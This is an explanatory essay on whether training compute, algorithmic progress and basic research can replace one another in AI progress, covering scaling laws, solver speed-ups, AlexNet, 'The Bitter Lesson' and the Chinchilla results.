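# Compute and basic research in AI progress, and whether one can replace the other

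## What compute, algorithmic progress and basic research mean, and what is in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve mainly because developers train them with more computing power ("compute") and researchers find methods that get more out of the same compute. How far one can replace the other matters to companies deciding whether to spend more on chips or researchers, governments that want a domestic AI industry, and officials who restrict chip exports hoping to slow a rival. They disagree on the answer, partly because they use the same few terms to mean different things.

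### Training, compute and loss

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it produces a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Training sets the parameters. A computer takes a passage from a huge collection of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows, adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely, and moves on to the next passage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes this as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. He regards most other techniques as ways of using what this process produces.

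Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives 0.69, a quarter gives 1.39, and certainty gives zero. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text. Some authors call it log-perplexity.

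Pretraining is called that because more training follows it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts, which is how the model learns to solve science problems or act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A model can therefore become much more useful while its pretraining loss stays the same.

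Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation for training compute, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model of 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. According to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which is about eight thousand times the compute in this example.

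All of this is training compute, the FLOP that go into one model. Developers also use compute to answer users and to run experiments that test new ideas before a full-sized run. The compute used for these experiments is research compute. The same chips can do any of these jobs, so you can't tell from the number of chips how much research they support. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the allocation of compute as a measurement in its own right because the company wants the public to see what resources go into building more capable models.

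Loss falls as training compute rises, and it does so regularly enough that researchers can fit a formula to it, a scaling law. Ho and colleagues start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from real training runs. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The two fractions are the added loss from a finite model and a finite dataset, and they shrink as N and D grow. If a developer raises both together, the loss falls along roughly a single curve as compute grows.

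In this invented example, E is 1.7, and the rest of the loss is 1.0 at 10^20 FLOP and halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. The middle column is calculated from these values. The right-hand column is for a better method, which the next part discusses.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.70 | 2.41 |
| 10^21 | 2.41 | 2.20 |
| 10^22 | 2.20 | 2.05 |
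| 10^23 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| 10^24 | 1.95 | 1.88 |

With the old method, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.50 and the next by only 0.25. More compute always helps here, but each further reduction of the same size takes a much larger increase.

Real curves are harder to read. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, plotted by date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Larger training runs and better methods both lower the loss, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed without knowing the FLOP used to train each model. Raschka wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

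### Algorithmic progress as saved compute

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much compute it saves. Algorithmic progress, in this sense, is any improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Ho and colleagues call one method twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute.

The compute-equivalent gain measures the size of the saving. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calculates it by dividing the old method's compute by the new method's, for two models that perform equally well. In the table, the old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.20 and the new one needs 10^21, so the gain is 10.

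Effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would have needed to do as well as the new one. It equals the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. With a tenfold gain, a run of 10^24 FLOP using the new method has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP. If a developer quadruples its training compute while its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold.

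This multiplication is convenient, but it assumes that better methods can replace compute, which is the question in dispute. If effective compute is all that matters, a developer with a tenth of the chips can always catch up by finding methods ten times as good. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the simple product with an extreme alternative, in which better methods raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, with 100 units of compute, raising the quality of methods from 10 to 100 would multiply capability by ten, but raising it further to 1,000 would have no effect.

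Reality seems to lie somewhere between, because some methods, called scale-dependent innovations, bring larger gains in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token, which might bring a gain of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. To allow for this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to match the old one with C.

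When the gain from better methods varies, there are several correct ways to measure how much better today's methods are. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes how much more compute the old methods would need to match today's results from how much less today's methods would need to match the old results. People often conflate the two. In Davidson's example, today's methods could match an old run of 10^20 FLOP with about 9 percent less compute, and an old run of 10^25 FLOP with three quarters less. The estimate also depends on the choice of test and target score. In image recognition, changing the target score alone can change the estimated halving time for required compute by a factor of ten.

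Estimates of algorithmic progress also differ in what they include. Researchers seldom observe this progress directly. They take the whole improvement, subtract what extra training compute would explain, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Economists do much the same with growth that capital and labour fail to explain. The remainder can include very different things. Gundlach and colleagues count as an "algorithm" a change as large as the move to the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, and one as small as a new schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much a model is adjusted at each training step. Ho and colleagues leave out everything that happens after pretraining.

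Gains from better data are hard to classify. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" and suggests that most of the measured gain probably comes from better training data, which would make the term "algorithmic progress" somewhat misleading. One of its examples is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3 percent of the training compute. This looks like a roughly thirtyfold gain in compute efficiency, but the figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

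### Basic research

Official research statistics follow the *Frascati Manual 2015* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which sorts research and development into three types. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes, and includes much of what AI companies call engineering. In the manual's computer science examples, studying the properties of general algorithms for handling large amounts of real-time data is basic research, studying spammers' business model to reduce spam is applied research, and turning researchers' code into a marketing product at a start-up is experimental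 development.

The OECD does not treat these as successive stages. Development can inform basic research, basic research can lead straight to a product, and the same staff may do all three. Both companies and universities may do basic research. It can pursue a broad goal, such as saving energy, as long as no specific use is in view; the OECD calls this oriented basic research. Copying or reverse-engineering somebody else's method is not research and development, because it yields nothing new to the industry.

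Under these definitions, a study of why loss follows a power law would be basic research, and a search for a way to process long documents with less compute would be applied research. Choosing how to filter web pages for next year's model is development at most, and some of that work is routine and falls outside the statistics.

Most of what researchers count as algorithmic progress seems similar to the filter. This is a judgement based on the kinds of work listed (optimisers, normalisation, training schedules and cleaner data), because the measurements don't sort gains by Frascati type. Raschka expects some of the coming gains in pretraining from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include in the training mix.

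The two classifications also use different criteria, since the OECD sorts work by its purpose and a compute-equivalent gain depends only on the result. A piece of theory may bring no gain for twenty years and then make a large one possible, and reimplementing a competitor's method may bring a tenfold gain without any research. A finding that algorithmic progress would halve if compute stopped growing would therefore be mainly about the refinement of known methods. It would not show where the next new design will come from, or whether anyone would find it without basic research.

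### Substitutes, complements and three separate questions

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as when a cook who runs out of butter fries in oil. Inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. A bakery with a single oven, for example, gains something from a second baker but almost nothing from a tenth. Most pairs fall between these cases. Economists measure where a pair falls using the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

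Two pairs of inputs are at issue in AI progress, and they are easy to confuse. The first is training compute and methods, which combine to make a model. The second is research compute and research labour (the thinking and coding that people or AI systems do), which combine to find the methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the second pair depend on each other, because researchers need chips to tell good ideas from bad ones, and chips need researchers to give them useful experiments to run. The strength of that dependence is disputed.

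The dispute as a whole comes down to three questions:

- Does more compute improve a model when the methods stay fixed?
- Does more compute speed up the discovery of methods?
- Does discovery need basic research outside the companies that build the largest models?

Scaling laws show that more compute improves the performance of a fixed method, with diminishing returns. They don't describe how investment in compute leads to the discovery of new methods. That requires a separate model, such as the one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). That model assumes that compute spills over into algorithmic progress, which rules out a runaway in which software improves itself without more chips. Someone who thinks testing ideas takes little compute would reject it and still accept every scaling law. Sanderson and colleagues found some support for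 this view in small experiments, where methods that help at every scale brought a combined gain of up to 3.5. They also note that researchers often first identify a method in small experiments even when it helps only in large runs, so using a method can take more compute than finding it.

Whether AI progress depends on basic research done outside the big companies is a further question, and there are several self-consistent answers. One person may hold that discovery takes enormous research compute and conclude that the big companies, which own most of it, can supply their own ideas. Another may agree about the compute but doubt that companies under commercial pressure will look far enough ahead. A third may think that the decisive ideas come from academics with modest machines, and that only a company with a very large cluster can then turn them into a leading model.

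Governments take a position on these questions, whether or not they state it. A compute-led strategy puts most new money into chips and data centres and little into research and researchers. The case for this strategy is strong if the methods already exist and the country can obtain them. But it relies on others to discover new methods and to publish or sell them.

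## Hardware, algorithms and neural network research from the 1980s to 2019

Computer scientists were comparing the gains from faster machines and better methods decades before anyone trained a large language model. The comparison is cleaner in some older fields than in AI, because researchers can still run an old program on a new computer and time it.

### Linear programming and other older fields

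In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology argued that algorithms had in many areas improved far faster than processors. Its report on federal computing research, *Designing a Digital Future*, gives an example from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. The example uses linear programming, which finds the cheapest or most profitable plan when all the costs and limits are simple sums, as when a factory decides how much of each product to make from a fixed stock of materials. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. In its discussion of supercomputers, the council also warned that buying current machines could "crowd out" the fundamental research that the next ones would need.

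The 82-year figure is an estimate that seems to be based on timings in Bixby (2017), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. Robert Bixby, who helped found the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, ran old and new versions of CPLEX on a single computer to solve a model with about 400,000 constraints and 1.6 million variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. These timings directly measure a speedup of about 43,500 times from software alone. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, as a rough allowance for the slower processors of 1988, gives 82 years.

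It is also based on one model and probably overstates the contribution of algorithms. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, averaged over a set of test models and found that algorithms contributed a factor of 3,300 and machines a factor of 1,600 between 1988 and 2004. By that measure, algorithms contributed about twice as much as machines, rather than 43 times as much. By 2017, Bixby saw little improvement in linear programming algorithms since 2004.

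*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for the next two decades. It included mixed-integer programming, where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries a firm sends.

| Source | What it sampled | Period | Speed-up from hardware | Speed-up from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Designing a Digital Future* | One linear programming model | 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 |
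| Bixby | Average of a set of linear programming models | 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 |
| Koch and colleagues | Linear programming models | 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 |
| Koch and colleagues | Mixed-integer models | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 |

Even these averages leave out many problems that new solvers finish in seconds, because the old solvers never finished them and a speed-up can only be calculated from two finishing times. One standard collection contains 149 problems that no solver from around 2001 could solve within 24 hours. According to Koch and colleagues, hard problems typically become solvable nearly always because of better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both cut the solving time, and once a problem is easy, almost all further gains come from hardware.

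They also doubt that anyone can fully separate the two. A program from 2001 gets almost no benefit from a processor with eight cores until somebody redesigns its algorithms, and a modern program won't run on a computer from 2001 at all. The only suitable method for solving one very large linear program, made public in 2008, needed about 256 gigabytes of memory. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days on a machine with too little memory. A later machine running modern code took 16.5 hours.

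Mixed-integer programming also has a case of basic research that went mostly unused in commercial software for decades. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that rules out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number answer, so the solver has less to search. Ralph Gomory published an algorithm based on cutting planes in the late 1950s, and mathematicians extended the theory through the 1970s and 1980s. Commercial solvers made little use of this work until 1998, when CPLEX's developers added cutting planes and some supporting features. The program became almost ten times faster from one version to the next, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023). Bixby labels that jump "Mined Theoretical Backlog" in his chart of the speed-ups. Measuring algorithmic progress by the speed of commercial software would date this gain to 1998 and miss the forty years of mathematics behind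 it.

Linear programming may be an unusual field. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a set of logical conditions), chess and Go, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs, for instance, improved by about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and hardware seemed to explain about half of that. Grace usually subtracted the contribution of hardware and attributed the rest to algorithms, as later researchers did for language models.

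Grace called the study a "collection of first glances" and advised readers to treat many of its estimates as optimistic, since people tend to write about problems where progress is fast. In satisfiability, for example, solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent a year in regular competitions, while surveys that picked their problems afterwards found much faster progress. The physics figures came from a document apparently meant to win support for large simulations. Grace also thought Grötschel's example was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups".

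Eight years later, Sherry and Thompson (2021) took a more systematic sample in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objecting that the President's Council had based a general claim on linear solvers alone. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms, each made up of all the known ways to solve one problem. Then they compared each family's average yearly improvement with that of processors between 1978 and 2017. Nearly half the families had hardly improved, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, usually because someone had found a way to avoid a calculation that grew exponentially.

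The answer depended heavily on the size of the problem. Algorithms beat hardware in 18 percent of families for inputs of a thousand items, 30 percent for a million and 43 percent for a billion. A better algorithm can save more work on larger inputs. For example, a simple method takes about n² steps to sort n items, and a good one takes about n log n. The good method reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and about 30 million for a billion. Bigger computers let people take on bigger problems, which makes better algorithms more valuable. In this respect, hardware and algorithms were complements well before anyone looked for the same pattern in language models.

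This survey is the most representative of the three, but only of textbook computer science. Sherry and Thompson counted only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer, and only reductions in the total work for the worst case. Their sample therefore excludes neural network training, which gives an approximate answer to a loosely defined problem. It also excludes methods whose advantage is spreading the same work over many processors, which turned out to matter a great deal for neural networks.

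On a fixed task, better methods can make up for twenty years or more of hardware progress. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran satisfiability solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems. For mixed-integer programming, Bixby estimated that modern software on a 1991 machine would beat 1991 software on a modern machine by a factor of about 300. These comparisons don't measure how much computing the researchers needed to find the better methods.

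### Two state programmes

Governments have also tried to advance AI by choosing a technology and funding it. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to produce a new kind of computer for AI within about ten years. *Aim of the Project* states the central assumption that logical inference from stored knowledge would be the core of future information processing. The researchers therefore adopted logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives the answers. They wanted special machines with many processors working on these inferences at once. The target was between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, when an ordinary workstation performed about 100,000.

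Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the project's cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about 417 million dollars, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. The project ended in 1992 after producing five models of its "parallel inference machine", one of them with 512 processors. The 512-processor model was the fastest and largest system of its kind in the world, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

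Few people wanted such a system. Ordinary workstations improved so quickly that they overtook the special hardware, and logic programming never became the common language of AI. The project did train a generation of Japanese computer scientists and advance the theory of parallel logic programming. It also alarmed other governments. The United States spent about a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, and Britain set up the Alvey Programme.

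In the early 2000s most machine learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks and preferred methods with firmer mathematical guarantees. The second programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, gained the support of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) in 2004. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto led it. Its members, who included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, wanted to understand how brains and machines could learn to perceive, and were not trying to develop a product. CIFAR spent a few hundred thousand dollars a year on the programme, about a hundredth of the Japanese project's annual budget, and much of it paid for the scattered researchers to meet and exchange unfinished ideas.

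In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train networks with many layers by pretraining one layer at a time, which revived interest in deep networks. In 2012 Hinton and two students built AlexNet, an image classifier that persuaded most of the field that deep networks worked. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

Two cases are not enough to show that governments should fund curious academics and leave hardware alone. People retell these two because one disappointed and the other succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the small programmes that backed unfashionable ideas and produced nothing. The budgets aren't comparable either, because the Japanese figure covers a whole institute and its machines, while universities and other grants paid for the Canadian group's salaries, students and computers. It is also unclear how much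 difference CIFAR made, since a group in Switzerland that did not depend on the programme was winning image recognition contests with neural networks on graphics chips in 2011.

The Fifth Generation project was also not a compute-led strategy in the sense used earlier. Its researchers did original work, and one of its purposes was to answer the complaint that Japan relied on other countries' ideas. Its mistake was to tie that research to one theory of intelligence and one type of machine for a decade. The Canadian group also made a risky bet on one theory, but it was not committed to one type of machine, so its members could buy a cheap and suitable chip when another industry produced one.

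### Why AlexNet needed four things at once

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet contest. Each program had five guesses to place a photograph in one of 1,000 categories. AlexNet's guesses missed the right category for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The network had about 60 million parameters. Its success depended on a training method, a network design, a dataset and a type of chip, and each would have achieved much less without the others.

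The network was trained with backpropagation. Each adjustment depends on whether a slight increase in each parameter would make the error larger or smaller. Backpropagation calculates this for all 60 million parameters by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers, starting from the error at the output. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, whereas testing the parameters one at a time would take 60 million runs for a single adjustment.

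AlexNet was a convolutional network, which kept the number of parameters manageable. Such a network slides each small filter, such as one that detects an edge, across the whole image, so it needs to learn that edge only once. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters of 363 weights each, about 35,000 weights in all. If every unit in that layer had had its own connection to every value in the image, the layer would have needed nearly 40 billion weights. No computer of the time could have trained that many, and no dataset could have determined them.

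The network also needed a lot of data, because with 60 million parameters it could have memorised a small collection of photographs and learned nothing that carried over to new ones. Earlier labelled collections typically held tens of thousands of images, while the ImageNet contest supplied 1.2 million. Even this was barely enough, and Krizhevsky and his colleagues had to shift, mirror and recolour the images for variety, and switch off random parts of the network during training so that it could not rely on memorised details.

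Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw images in video games, made it possible to train AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. GPUs perform many identical multiplications at once, and convolution and backpropagation consist mostly of these. Training took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. The network didn't fit in one card's memory, so the team split it between the two. They wrote that faster GPUs and larger datasets would be enough to improve their results.

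LeCun combined backpropagation with convolutional networks at Bell Labs in 1989. The resulting networks could read handwritten digits, but for the next two decades they did not outperform other methods at recognising ordinary photographs. In a 2013 email that Grace reprints, LeCun described AlexNet's method as "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)" and credited its success to a "ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs". LeCun may be partial, since he has the best claim to the older method, and his explanation leaves out the dataset. But it fits the dates, because the method was more than twenty years old and the chips were new.

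The four ingredients came from different kinds of research. Convolutional networks grew out of basic research on vision. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found that individual cells responded to edges in particular places. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built a layered network based on that model. Several people discovered backpropagation independently. Hinton, the psychologist David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, who wanted to know how a network could form its own internal representations, popularized it in a 1986 paper.

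Creating ImageNet resembled building a scientific instrument. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues, first at Princeton and then at Stanford, took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words compiled by Princeton psychologists, and paid online workers to label the pictures. GPUs came from commercial product development funded by sales to people who play video games, though Nvidia's software for using them in general computation owed something to earlier research at Stanford.

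Basic research supplied the oldest ideas, academics supplied the data, and a consumer market supplied the compute. The Canadian programme's best-known result, the layer-by-layer training of 2006, turned out to be unnecessary, since AlexNet learned directly from labelled images. The programme helped AlexNet by keeping skilled people working on neural networks until the data and chips were available, a contribution that would be missing from any estimate of compute saved.

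### Falling compute requirements after AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much less compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Using public versions of these networks, they multiplied the number of operations per training image by the number of images each network processed before reaching that accuracy. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the dataset and half as many operations per pass. On average, the compute required halved every 16 months.

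Over the same seven years, hardware became about 11 times more efficient. Hernandez and Brown based this figure on the assumption that Moore's law held at its original rate, a doubling every two years, rather than on measurements of the chips that AI researchers bought. The 44-fold gain is also less certain than it looks. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through the data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Changing how quickly the learning rate fell during training often altered the later networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. On the other hand, the compute needed to reach a harder accuracy target had nearly the same halving time, 17 months. Progress was faster in machine translation, where efficiency rose 61-fold in three years with the arrival of the Transformer.

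Hernandez and Brown thought 44 was probably too low as a measure of progress in image recognition, because the calculation starts with AlexNet and so leaves out the progress AlexNet itself made. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to reach its accuracy. Koch and colleagues had the same difficulty with problems that the old solvers could not finish. The most valuable advances make something possible for the first time, and a ratio of the computation needed before and after can't measure them.

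Methods improved faster than chips between 2012 and 2019, 44-fold against 11-fold, but developers were also buying far more chips. Hernandez and Brown cite an earlier OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law would explain about a factor of eight over those six years, and nearly all the rest came from spending more and running more chips in parallel. Efficiency gains to 2018 were about 25-fold, and multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. By this measure, compute contributed far more than methods did, mainly because of higher spending rather than Moore's law.

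Some of the efficiency gain also came from compute. EfficientNet's designers relied on architecture search, in which a computer tries many network designs and keeps the best ones. EfficientNet was 1.8 times as efficient as the best earlier network that Hernandez and Brown tested. They counted this gain as algorithmic progress but did not count the compute spent on the search. Most of the other improvements were ideas about structure. For example, residual connections let signals skip layers, and batch normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Hernandez and Brown could not say how much each improvement had contributed, because the gains do not simply multiply.

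### "The Bitter Lesson" and the replies to it

In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. This is narrower than the claim people often cite the essay for, that AI needs only more compute. Sutton wrote that researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case the obvious way to do better is to build in human knowledge of the problem. This helps at first and is satisfying. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that cannot.

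He gave four examples. In chess, deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, features that networks learned replaced those that researchers had designed by hand.

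Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as computation grows. Researchers have to invent the particular forms of each that work. He advised them to look for methods that can discover the complexity of the world, rather than build systems that contain what people have already discovered. His argument implies that a lot of clever research will be wasted if its value depends on computers staying as they are, but not that governments should buy chips instead of employing scientists.

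Sutton's essay relies on a handful of well-known cases and contains no measurements. Grace's estimates suggest that even in chess, about half of the improvement came from software. This is consistent with Sutton's argument, because much of the better software may have been better search. But it does mean that "leveraging computation" took decades of work on methods as well as decades of faster processors.

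Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He wanted to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity, and argued that every success so far had needed a lot of that ingenuity. Convolutional networks were his main example. Sutton presents them as a success for learning, but people built in the assumption that an object stays the same object when it moves across an image. People also design a suitable network for each new type of problem, so in Brooks's view the human contribution has moved rather than disappeared. The arithmetic of AlexNet's first layer supports him, because without the built-in assumption about moving objects, the computation would have been infeasible in 2012.

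Brooks also objected to the resources that networks require. He argued that they need enormous datasets where a person may need only a few examples, and that only very large companies can afford to train the biggest ones. He also pointed out that Moore's law was slowing and that the machines used far more power than the 20 watts or so of a human brain. His objection about ingenuity has held up better than his doubts about hardware. Training compute kept growing very quickly after 2019 because developers were willing to pay for more chips, even as each chip improved more slowly. The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest, because Sutton asked which methods win as compute grows, while Brooks asked how much human work goes into making them.

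In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks ran slowly on ordinary processors, and the field largely gave up on them. They took off when researchers began running them on GPUs, chips developed for video games. Hooker compares two projects that trained networks to recognise cats. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

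If Hooker is right, "general methods that leverage computation" partly means methods that happen to suit existing computers. Sutton's historical record would then be biased, since it contains no examples of good ideas that never got a suitable chip, and their absence makes the bias hard to test for. Hooker suggests that capsule networks, a later design of Hinton's, may be losing out today because they need operations that current AI chips perform badly, but they may also just be a weaker idea. Developing a new chip takes years and tens of millions of dollars, so hardly anyone will build one to test such an idea.

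The argument matters for public spending because a country that fills its data centres with hardware for today's neural networks makes those networks easier to improve and other approaches relatively harder to try. The Fifth Generation project took the opposite risk by building machines for an unproven approach, and failed.

However, researchers can sometimes find ways to use hardware that initially didn't suit their work. Linear programming was at a disadvantage in the move to GPUs because its calculations involve huge tables made up almost entirely of zeros, and GPUs work best on tables with few zeros. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs. Since then, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), researchers have learned to solve linear programs effectively on them.

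## Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms, 2020–2024

Hernandez and Brown had rerun past image recognition networks, but rerunning a decade of language models was too expensive. Researchers instead collected published results and fitted curves to them, starting from the scaling laws. Those laws came from developers' need to decide how large a model to train, and on how much text, with a fixed amount of compute.

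### Two answers about model size and data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, gave the first influential answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell smoothly as a power of compute, L ∝ C^−0.05, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11 percent. The network's shape seemed to matter much less, since varying its width-to-depth ratio by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

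But with an exponent that small, lowering the loss by 3 percent takes about 1.8 times the compute. Small differences in loss therefore become large factors when researchers convert them into compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget, C, between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. A developer with a hundred times more compute should therefore train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text, and stop long before the loss levels off. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers mostly followed this approach. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

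Kaplan and colleagues pointed out a contradiction in their own 2020 results. Their formula for avoiding overfitting, where a model memorises its training text, required data to grow with compute as C^0.54, much faster than the C^0.27 they predicted for compute-efficient training. At around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the predicted loss would be lower than so little data could support. They guessed that Transformers might have extracted all the reliable information in text by that scale.

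Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that developers were using too little data. They trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and data. In one method, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and plotted the final loss against model size. Each budget produces a U-shaped curve, with the best model size at the bottom. A model that is too small can't make full use of the text, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has been trained on enough text.

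By this method, the best model size grew with compute as C^0.49, and the other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Model size and training data should therefore grow about equally, each roughly tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold. The data exponent, between 0.50 and 0.54, is close to what Kaplan and colleagues had needed to avoid overfitting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later disputed the very narrow confidence intervals on the 0.46 estimate. A refit raised that estimate to 0.51, closer to those from the other two methods.

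Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction at full scale by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

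Because Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher, it also took less compute to run. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differed in their optimiser, mix of training text and a few other details, and because they were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

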